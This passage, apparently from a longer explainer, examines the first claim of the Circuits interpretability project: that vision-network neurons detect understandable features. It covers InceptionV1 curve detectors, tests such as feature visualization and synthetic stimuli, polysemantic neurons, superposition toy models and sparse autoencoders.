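# Do Neurons in Vision Networks Detect Understandable Features? The First Claim of the Circuits Project

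## What does the claim say, and how can a neuron's meaning be tested?

A neural network that classifies images turns the pixels of a photograph into a label through a long series of simple calculations. Training, rather than a programmer, produces these calculations by adjusting millions of numbers (the weights) until the labels come out right. The people who build a network therefore know how well it performs but usually not what its parts compute, which is what interpretability research tries to find out. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by six OpenAI researchers in the online journal Distill, proposed that these parts are much easier to understand than most people assumed. It argued that a network consists of features a person can name, such as curves, wheels or floppy ears, and that patient study of single neurons will find them.

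### InceptionV1

Their examples come from InceptionV1, which *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced as GoogLeNet. It set the state of the art in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. By 2020 it was an old model. Distill reports that it has around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one at a time.

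The network takes in a color image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights, most of them convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters, each a grid of weights. The layer lays a filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and a constant, and writes the sum into a new grid. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum at the next position. One filter thus fills one grid of outputs, a channel. Because the weights are the same at every position, the Circuits researchers treat the whole channel as a single neuron that runs many times over, once per patch. A last step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative sums into zero:

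a = max(0, w·h + b)

Here h stands for the values under the filter, w for the weights and b for the constant. The result, a, is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when a is above zero.

Most of InceptionV1 consists of nine blocks, each of which runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their channels. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) uses the usual names for these blocks, which run from mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a up to mixed5b and are often shortened to 3a, 3b, 4a and so on. Block 3b has 480 channels, each a grid of 28 by 28 positions, and 4e has 832 channels of 14 by 14. A neuron's name gives its block and its number. For example, 3b:379, a curve detector, is one of the 480 channels in mixed3b, and 4e:55, in a later block, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

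Depth also determines how much of the image can affect a neuron. Each neuron takes its values from a patch of the layer below, so the window on the original image grows with depth. Adding up the filter sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list gives a window at most 91 pixels wide for a neuron in 3b, which could detect an arc or a patch of fur but is unlikely to detect a whole dog that fills the frame. From 4b onward, the window can be wider than the image.

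### The wording of the claim

The essay's first claim is that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks," that they "correspond to directions," and that they "can be rigorously studied and understood." Olah and colleagues define each noun in this claim in an attached glossary. A direction is a linear combination of the neurons in one layer. Its value for an image x is the sum of the neurons' activations a₁(x), a₂(x), …, each multiplied by a fixed number.

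f(x) = v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + … + vₙaₙ(x)

The list of multipliers v is the direction. If one multiplier is 1 and the rest are 0, the direction is a single neuron. A feature is any function that assigns one number to each image, and the features of a network are its directions.

This definition alone excludes almost nothing, since every network has directions and every direction yields a number. A *meaningful* feature must also be one that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", and the glossary gives curves and floppy ears as examples. The response can be noisy or imperfect and still count. The word "genuinely" excludes a neuron that merely tends to fire when curves happen to be present. "Articulable" means that someone can put the property into words, which ties the definition to human vocabulary. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological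 Neural Systems* (2023) instead defines a feature by whether people can discern it, as measured in psychophysics experiments, and requires no verbal description.

Olah and colleagues call the claim deliberately speculative. They follow the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, that the cell is the unit of structure in living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. The third, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues conclude that a strong claim is worth stating even if it may turn out false. Their other two claims are that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand, and that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They acknowledge that circuits research could survive if this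 last claim, called universality, were false, but they don't say the same of the claim about features.

The claim about features bundles together several statements of very different strength, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence for another:

- *Some neurons are clean detectors.* A handful of well-studied cases would establish this.
- *The typical neuron or direction is understandable.* Olah and colleagues say so outright, on the strength of "thousands of hours" spent with individual neurons. No number of handpicked cases can establish it; it needs a fair sample and some agreed way of telling whether a person has understood.
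- *The basic unit is a direction*, of which a single neuron is only a special case.

The last of these had the least evidence. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) compared single neurons with random directions and found that the random directions often look interpretable too, though less often than neurons do. They added that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether any particularly meaningful ones exist. The 2020 essay still favored directions because neurons like 4e:55 respond to several unrelated things, which makes the single neuron look like the wrong unit.

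### The disagreement in 2020

Many researchers would have found the modest version of the claim too obvious to need defending. In the standard account of deep learning, networks combine edges into parts and parts into objects, and a small number of papers reported neurons for eyes, heads and cars. Others thought this account was a myth. Olah and colleagues describe the dispute as hard to pin down and only partly published, in part because people lacked the words to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with an object.

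The best-known doubts concerned texture. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that looks only at small patches and ignores how they are arranged. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right class was among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time, suggesting that whole shapes were hardly necessary. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks including InceptionV1 on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of InceptionV1's answers that matched either cue, 68.8% matched the texture and 31.2% the shape. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time.

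That result now looks weaker. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture covered the background as well as the object, that the textures contained pieces of shape, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. They instead removed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 (a later and deeper classifier) with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away. When they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%, compared with 76% for people. They did not test InceptionV1, so the correction applies to it only by analogy, but one would roughly expect a network full of curve detectors to depend on local shape.

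These texture experiments measure the final answer of a whole network. A network could contain excellent detectors for curves and wheels and still label an image by its fur texture. The results count against the idea that classification depends on assembling whole objects, but they provide little evidence about what a given neuron responds to. The essay also mentions the doubt that networks rely on patterns too faint for people to perceive. If some directions track such patterns, that weakens the claim about the typical direction, but a neuron identified as a curve detector may still detect curves.

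Other sceptics went after the neurons themselves. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether selective neurons matter. They scored each neuron by comparing μ_max, its average activation for its favorite class, with μ_rest, its average for all other classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A selectivity score of 1 means that the neuron fires for only one class. Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons by fixing their activations at zero, then measured how much worse the network performed. Selective neurons were no more important than unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they were if anything less important (a rank correlation of −0.428). This is evidence against the view that a network recognizes cats in a "cat neuron". It is much weaker evidence against the claim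 in *Zoom In*, because a curve detector serves hundreds of classes and would score low on this index even though it is meaningful. Morcos and colleagues say that they examined selectivity for classes, not for features in general. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that ablating a neuron in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place.

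A few months after the essay, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) challenged the claim more directly in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They compared several measures of selectivity on neurons in AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, and found that the measures gave divergent estimates. They also counted hits and false alarms for supposed object detectors, as one would for a medical test. The neurons missed many of the objects they were meant to detect and fired at many others. Gale and colleagues concluded that image classifiers learn no object detectors in their hidden layers. That is a strong conclusion, but it applies to whole objects and not to curves or textures. The study still points to a real weakness in older reports, which tended to show only the images that made a neuron fire hardest.

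### Three basic tests

The first of the basic tests, *feature visualization*, synthesizes an image that makes a neuron fire as strongly as possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, present it as the counterpart of an old method in neuroscience, the search for the stimulus that a brain cell prefers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert start from random noise. They calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation (the gradient), shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat, 2,560 times for most of their pictures. In symbols, the goal is

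x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, the regularizer, and λ sets how heavily it counts. For a direction, f(x) takes the place of a(x).

Without the penalty, the procedure finds images full of fine, meaningless noise that still excite the neuron strongly. One remedy penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. Another, which the 2017 article relies on, randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. This alters a(x) instead of adding a separate R(x), but it also suppresses the noise. A third remedy uses a learned model of what photographs look like. It produces the most realistic images but also the least trustworthy ones, because nobody can be sure which parts came from the neuron and which from the learned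 model.

Feature visualization provides causal evidence. If the resulting image contains a curve, the curve is there because it raised the neuron's activation, not because curves tend to appear alongside something else that did. The weakness is that the method yields only one extreme example. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show a neuron in layer 4a whose optimized image looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, relay a worse hypothetical case, a neuron that responds to random static. Its optimal input may be a plain gray square, the average of all possible static, which looks like none of the images that make the neuron fire in practice.

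*Dataset examples* guard against that. The researcher runs a large collection of real photographs through the network and looks at the ones that activate the neuron, either the top few or, better, a sample from every level of activation. If the dataset contains a second kind of stimulus that the optimized image left out, it has a good chance of turning up here. One of the photographs that activated the fur neuron showed a spoon that was close enough to dog fur in color and texture to set it off. But features often occur together in real photographs, and the activation is one number for the whole patch, so it doesn't show which part was responsible. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that many of the images that most excite 3b:379 are pictures of clocks, and someone who saw only those images might well call it a clock detector.

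Researchers can test whether a neuron responds to clocks or to curves by drawing the images themselves. These images are called *synthetic stimuli*, and one might be an arc of known radius and orientation on a blank background. The researcher changes one property at a time, records the neuron's activation, and plots the activation against the property to get a tuning curve. The method comes from visual neuroscience, where experimenters favor simple stimuli because they can transform them smoothly, as Wang and Ponce (2022) explain in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*. It gives exact answers to questions that photographs cannot settle, because the curves in photographs are not labeled with their radii.

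Testing a neuron with drawings requires the researcher to have a hypothesis already. Drawn arcs show how a neuron responds to arcs, but not whether it also responds to cats. Drawings also differ from the photographs a network trained on, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that networks perform poorly under such shifts, so a weak response to a line drawing may mean little. The method also becomes more laborious higher up in the network. Arcs are easy to generate, but for a neuron that seems to detect dog heads, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model from many angles.

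The tests fail in different ways, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one result. Olah and colleagues consider an optimized image together with dataset examples already quite strong evidence. But all three tests show only what makes a neuron fire, not what the rest of the network does with the signal. Leavitt and Morcos complain that pictures of single neurons encourage people to assume that each neuron handles some well-defined part of the task. To learn how the network uses the signal, researchers have to follow the weights into and out of the neuron, or change them.

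## Do InceptionV1's curve detectors really detect curves?

The Circuits researchers applied all three tests to one small family of neurons and also traced its weights. Block 3b of InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors, each with its own preferred orientation. According to Olah and colleagues, they respond most strongly to a curved line or boundary with a radius of around 60 pixels. The researchers chose curves partly because nearly everyone agrees that networks learn edge detectors in their first layer, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, and 3b is close enough to the pixels that a patient person can trace its connections back to them.

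The essay gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four are about what makes the neurons fire, and three are about the weights. Most of the measurements come from two follow-up articles by the same group.

### What makes the neurons fire

The essay starts with feature visualization. Whenever the team optimized an image to activate one of the ten neurons, a curve appeared, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing images that differed from one another. That reward should have exposed any neuron that responds equally strongly to two things, as 4e:55 does to cats and cars. A weaker second response might still have been missed, so the team next examined how a single neuron, 3b:379, responded to photographs.

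3b:379 activates on 11% of image patches, usually weakly, and its average value before the ReLU is about −200. The team sampled photographs from every level of activation and found a gradual change. The strongest activations came from arcs much like the optimized image, and weak ones came from arcs that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

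Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, then labeled over 800 of these images by hand without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and images with no curve. His labels matched the neuron well when it fired strongly but not when it fired weakly, because he found no curve in many of the images that made 3b:379 fire weakly. Weak firing is also far more common than strong firing, so most of the neuron's activity falls in the range where the evidence is poorest. Clear curves make up only a small fraction of the images that make the neuron fire weakly or not at all, but there are so many such images that they seem to include most of the curves in ImageNet.

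The team blamed this partly on labeling errors and the rarity of curves, and for that reason gave no precision-recall curve, which plots the share of a detector's responses that are correct against the share of its targets that it finds. Gale and colleagues demanded similar evidence for supposed object detectors, so the omission is a real gap.

In its place the team used a measure that gives strong activations more weight, on the grounds that they have more influence on later layers. The expected value of a neuron is its average activation, the sum of each possible activation a multiplied by its probability p(a):

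E[a] = Σ p(a) · a

Suppose a neuron outputs 10 in 9% of cases, 200 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest. Its average output is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9, and the outputs of 200 contribute 2 of that, or 69%. By the same calculation, curves and imperfect curves contribute 55% of the average activation of neuron 3b:379.

Whether 55% is a lot depends on the other 45%, which the team attributes to labeling mistakes and to noisy images that activate the neuron by accident. To check, they traced the activations back to the neurons in 3a that had caused them and visualized those neurons' contributions. Many of the supposedly unrelated images turned out to contain faint curves. After looking at hundreds of arcs, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether the faint curves were real, and the team suggests that 3b:379 is better than a person at finding curves in such cases. They may well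 be right, but the argument is awkward because it relies on the neuron's own inputs over the judgment of the only human labeler, who was also an author. A second labeler with no stake in the answer would have been more convincing.

Synthetic stimuli avoid the labeling problem. Drawn arcs excited 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset, and the arcs that excited it most had the same orientation and curvature as the optimized image. Color made little difference, and it didn't matter whether the shape was filled in. Tight arcs excited the neuron over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones, as expected, because a tight arc contains more directions and a full circle contains them all.

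A neuron that responded to any edge with roughly the right slant might pass some of these tests. The team therefore also drew corners and rounded them step by step into arcs, and the peak response rose with each step. Straight edges within a narrow band of orientations do excite the neuron somewhat, which the team interprets as a response to a curve of infinite radius.

The drawings also showed that changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see shift the activation by several standard deviations. The team describes curve detectors as fragile and expects less restricted changes to the pixels to disrupt them more. The activation of 3b:379 therefore follows curvature only roughly, with sudden jumps, and can't be used to measure it. The definition of a meaningful feature allows for noise, but this is a lot for the best-studied neuron in the network.

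The neurons also respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, an effect the team calls combing, so "curve detector" is a slightly simplified name. The team suggests several explanations without favoring any, including that some real curves have such lines, like the spokes of wheels and the markings on clocks, that combing helps detect fur, and that it is a by-product of how the network builds its line detectors. Line detectors show the same effect, and so do curve detectors in networks trained on scenes instead of objects.

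Tests with drawings can mislead if they aren't checked against photographs. In the drawn-arc test, neuron 4a:406, one block further up, seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also has puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it fires for the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it detects tilted circles in three dimensions.

The joint tuning argument is about how the ten neurons respond as a family. The team took photographs that excited one neuron and rotated them. That neuron's activation fell in a roughly bell-shaped curve on either side of its preferred orientation, and as it fell, the next neuron's activation rose. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, whatever that thing is. According to the essay, the neurons together cover the full 360 degrees, but the follow-up tested them with drawn arcs and found two large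 gaps in 3b's coverage and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations help to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later found more curve detectors with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating features that neurons mix together.

Later researchers have kept using the drawn-arc test. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied it to curve features in vision transformers, a newer type of network that cuts an image into patches. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) returned to InceptionV1 with a method that can treat a small block of directions as a single feature. One such block stayed active for arcs of every orientation and encoded the orientation within the block. On this view, the ten neurons all respond to one circular feature, each at a different orientation. 3b:379 would still be a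 curve detector, but the result weakens the idea that a single direction is the natural unit.

### Reading and rewriting the weights

The remaining arguments are about how the network produces these responses and how it uses them. A curve detector in 3b gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in the block below. A five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects a curve neuron in 3a to one in 3b. If the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc. A neuron's activation starts as a weighted sum, so a short piece of curve anywhere along this arc adds to the sum, and a complete arc adds to it at every point. Curves in the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they lower the sum. A straight edge lines up with only part of the arc, which would explain why it produces a weak response.

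Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show that the pattern of weights rotates with a curve detector's preferred orientation, so someone who understands one detector largely understands the rest. To make the pattern easy to see, they selected four detectors with clean weights, 90 degrees apart; the full set is messier. They also trained a new network in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly but also learned curve detectors, which counts as a modest successful prediction.

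The grids of weights are approximate because they combine two successive steps of the network and leave out a ReLU between them. Many small weights into the curve detectors also remain unexplained. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but they concede that their arguments cannot rule out a rare one.

The sixth argument is that later neurons use these neurons to detect curved things, as we would expect if they detect curves. Block 4a contains detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces that depend on the curve neurons in 3b. A circle detector, for instance, combines curve neurons of different orientations, with weights that rotate to match. The same arrangement on a smaller scale produces small circle detectors two blocks earlier. If the neurons in 3b detected clocks instead, their use in a spiral detector would be harder to explain. This evidence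 partly answers the objection that pictures of single neurons reveal nothing about their role.

The last and most ambitious argument is that if the researchers understood the algorithm, they should be able to write it themselves. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference talk, Olah (2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors, without any training. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the handmade curve detectors with the originals on drawn arcs and finds that they respond in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

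Someone with a badly mistaken account of the weights probably could not have used it to build working curve detectors. But this success shows only that the algorithm can detect curves. The claim that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm depends on the interpretation of its actual weights. The handmade detectors are also simpler than the originals and lack their tolerance for different colors and textures.

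### How far to trust feature visualization

Olah and colleagues give feature visualization a special role because they think it establishes causation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) question the value of this evidence. They show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead, but their more important results concern unaltered networks.

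One check used the ordinary InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues made an optimized image for each neuron in the last layer, because each of these neurons stands for a known class. They reasoned that a good optimized image of a cat should excite much the same neurons on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. They compared the patterns of activation in each layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimized images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, which means that a photograph of a cat was about as similar to an optimized image of a cat as to a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

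The other result is a theorem. Suppose you know which image excites a neuron most, which excites it least, and the two activations, f_max and f_min. You want a rule D that predicts the neuron's activation for any other image. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for every neural network function f and every rule D there is another such function f′ with exactly the same extreme images and values, for which

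max over x of | f′(x) − D(x) | ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

Someone who ignored the images and always guessed the midpoint between f_max and f_min would never be off by more than this. So in the worst case, the optimized images don't help at all. Even with them, a viewer can't be guaranteed to tell whether a new image will bring the neuron closer to its maximum or its minimum. The result also holds for several narrower classes of function, and fails only under very strong assumptions, such as that the function is constant.

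Neither result shows that the curve detectors don't detect curves. The check concerns neurons at the end of the network, whose optimized images have to pass through every layer, while a neuron in 3b is only a few layers from the pixels. The theorem is about what is guaranteed for an arbitrary function, and trained neurons may behave much better than that. But together the two results limit what "causal" can mean here. The curve in an optimized image causes the neuron to fire on that image, but it doesn't follow that curves make it fire on photographs.

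For 3b:379, that step has other support. The drawn arcs and the rotated photographs do not depend on feature visualization. Cammarata's labels depend on it only in that he judged the orientation of each curve against the optimized image. The weights also depend on it a little, because researchers have to know what the neurons in 3a detect before they can interpret the connections, and Olah says that the team often used optimized images as names for neurons. For curves, they could also test the 3a neurons with drawn arcs, which removes most of this concern. The faint curves in the "unrelated" photographs depend on feature visualization more, because the team used it to make them visible. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for exploring a network but advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis, and most of the evidence on curves still holds if we follow that advice.

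### Beyond the curve detectors

Independent support came from neuroscience more than a year before the essay. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, treated AlexNet as an experimenter would treat a monkey's brain. They showed it 362 simple white shapes that an earlier study had used on neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the primate visual system where many cells respond to curved parts of an object's outline. A standard model describes such a cell by the curvature c and the angular position θ that it prefers:

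response ∝ exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(θ − μ_θ)² / 2σ_θ²)

The two μ's are the preferred values, and the two σ's set how quickly the response falls off around them. Many AlexNet units fit this model about as well as good V4 neurons did. The best unit had a correlation of 0.77 with the model's predictions and kept its preferences when the shapes moved, which put it close to the best monkey cells. In an untrained copy of the network, only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5 and none reached the upper range, so most of the effect comes from training, not the architecture.

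The resemblance has limits. One early unit fit the model very well and seemed to prefer a sharp point at the upper left, but in photographs it responded best to plain lines at a certain slant. When the shapes moved 13 pixels, its preferences among them changed completely. Units in the middle layers were more convincing and often responded to the borders of objects, such as the lower edge of a dog's paw. In the deepest layers, the most V4-like units responded several times more strongly to natural images than to any of the shapes. Since these results come from AlexNet, they don't show that 3b:379 in particular detects curves, but they make it much less likely that the Circuits researchers read curvature tuning into their own pictures.

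A feature that nobody was looking for is a stronger test of the general claim, because researchers are less likely to have seen only what they expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Tests with optimized images, photographs and drawn patterns all support this description. The neurons take their input from two groups in the layer below, one for fine textures and one for smooth ones, and their output helps later neurons detect the boundaries of objects. Similar neurons appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet. The evidence is nearly as varied as it is for curve detectors.

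The evidence for dog-head detectors is weaker. In his talk, Olah asks whether neuron 4b:409 detects dog heads, or only snouts, or a kind of fur found on heads. He concludes that it detects heads because an optimized image shows snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement. Geirhos and colleagues warn against using optimized images as confirmation in this way. The weights offer better support. Over several layers, the network keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. When the team removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right. This shows that the network uses the neuron, but not exactly which part of the animal the neuron responds to.

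Gale and colleagues also tested neurons in GoogLeNet that others had described as object detectors, and reached a negative verdict on these too. A head detector may correctly not fire for a dog seen from behind, so a miss by their standard is not always a failure. But the essay has no blind labels or tuning curves for its dog-head neuron that could answer their criticism. The team likewise understood the early layers better than the later ones. Olah estimated in 2020 that they understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of about 80% in the early layers.

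## Why do some neurons respond to unrelated things?

The curve detectors are among the network's cleanest neurons, but neuron 4e:55 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if the things that excite it are unrelated. A dog-head detector that fires for heads facing left and heads facing right would not qualify, because both are dog heads.

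Olah and colleagues use feature visualization to argue against the idea that cats and cars share some property too subtle for people to notice. The optimized images for 4e:55 contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element. This is good evidence that the neuron has several distinct triggers. It is weaker evidence that the triggers have nothing in common, since the images could contain a shared property that nobody would recognize. But a property that nobody can put into words would not make 4e:55 a meaningful feature in the essay's sense.

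According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), researchers discussed the possibility of such neurons as early as 1981. Neuroscientists call a similar property in brains mixed selectivity. In 2017, Olah and two co-authors had already described a neuron that responds to both animal faces and car bodies, and concluded from it that neurons may not be the right units of meaning.

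Neurons that respond to unrelated things make a network's weights much harder to interpret. Suppose 4e:55 has a large positive weight to some later neuron. The weight may help that neuron detect cars or cats, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, a single weight stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections, which we can't consider individually. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a trained network, so that each meaning has its own unit, or to train networks that don't mix meanings in the first place.

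### A car detector spread over dog neurons

Olah and colleagues base their explanation for the mixing on one circuit. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars, and its weights make sense because they make it respond to wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top. The weights to the next layer spread the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly detect other things, in particular dogs, where one would expect another car detector. They named this superposition.

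The Circuits researchers believe that a network saves neurons by having some of them respond to unrelated things, such as dogs and cars. A car excites a group of dog neurons in certain proportions, and a later neuron can detect the car by adding up their activations, weighted in those proportions. The earlier layer then needs no neuron reserved for cars. A dog excites some of the same neurons, but in different proportions, so it adds little to the sum. This works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. It works better in layers with many neurons, because a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

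Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate." A clean car detector came before the mixing, which is convincing evidence that the network didn't mix cars and dogs simply because it couldn't tell them apart. But the circuit doesn't establish why it did mix them. The essay reports a single case and doesn't measure how well later layers recover the car signal, or whether the network was short of neurons.

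### Three features in two dimensions

Two years later, a group that again included Olah showed that a network really can gain by storing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks so small that every weight was open to inspection, on invented data whose features they knew in advance. Each input x is a list of n feature values rather than an image. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then restore it:

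h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions, and b is a list of constants. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, in which each feature counts according to its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

With three features, two dimensions and b set to zero, the three directions can be arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of each arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, x is (1, 0, 0) and WᵀWx is (1, −0.5, −0.5). The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the output is (1, 0, 0), which equals x. If the first two features are active, WᵀWx is (0.5, 0.5, −1), so the network outputs 0.5 for each of them, half the true value. If all three are active, the arrows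 cancel and the output is zero.

Whether this arrangement pays depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is fully present with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise absent. The squared error is 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, which gives an average of

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The network could instead give two features a dimension each and drop the third. Its error would then be 1 whenever the third feature was present, or p on average. When p is 10%, the average error is 0.0165 with sharing and 0.1 with dropping a feature, about six times as much. When p is 50%, sharing has the larger average error, 0.56 compared with 0.5.

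This result depends on the ReLU. Without it, the values of −0.5 would stay in the output as errors. The average loss from sharing would then be 1.5p + 1.5p², and dropping a feature would give a lower loss for every p. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

Their trained networks behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data stored only the two most important features. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The switch between arrangements was abrupt, like a phase change in physics. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently repeated the basic experiments, and the Redwood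 group added that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions.

The toy model therefore shows that superposition is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. The model also doesn't directly explain polysemantic *neurons*, because its compressed layer h has no ReLU of its own, and any rotation of h would work equally well. In InceptionV1, each neuron has its own ReLU, which gives features some reason to line up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues propose that this tendency competes with crowding, which pushes features out of line with single neurons. In their experiments, superposition affected the less important features first. If the same holds in InceptionV1, a common and widely used feature such as a curve could well have its own neurons, while cars share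 neurons with other features.

The paper also changes what "feature" means. Elhage and colleagues reject the old requirement that people understand the property, because a network might discover something people don't yet have a concept for. They instead define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. This definition makes the essay's first claim harder to refute, because a polysemantic neuron now counts as a sign that the network is too small rather than as evidence against understandable features.

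### Crowding or accident

A neuron can also become polysemantic in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that weights start as random numbers, so one neuron may happen to be the best starting point for two unrelated features. Training then strengthens the neuron's response to both. They show that regularization, a penalty added during training, and noise in the neurons can each produce this result.

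Such collisions are likely even when there are many more neurons than features. If 256 features each settle at random on one of 4,096 neurons, about eight pairs of features will share a neuron. A collision does little harm if the two features never occur together. If they often did, the network would make errors and training would tend to separate them, so this mechanism should matter most for features that rarely occur together, such as cats and cars.

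*What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents this as a second origin that can operate alongside crowding. The car circuit is compatible with both. Even with a clean car detector in mixed4c, an accident of initialization might have caused the car signal to land on neurons in the next layer that were already becoming dog detectors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that polysemantic responses alone don't establish the cause. To demonstrate superposition in the strict sense, researchers have to recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions, and a list of neurons with several labels each doesn't do that. The remedy also depends on the cause. Better training might remove accidental mixing without losing anything, but removing the mixing from a network that is truly short of neurons would mean losing something else.

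### Unmixing the neurons

If features are sparse and lie along directions, it should be possible to find the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that attempts this. It takes a, the list of a layer's activations at one position in the image, and approximates it as a sum:

a ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(a) dᵢ

The dᵢ are directions that the SAE learns, usually several times as many as there are neurons. The strength of feature i at this position is fᵢ(a), which is never negative, and b is a list of constants. Training reduces the approximation error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the feature strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so the SAE must describe each patch of the image with only a few directions. In 2023, researchers used SAEs to extract interpretable features from language models, where neurons that respond to only one kind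 of thing seem to be rare.

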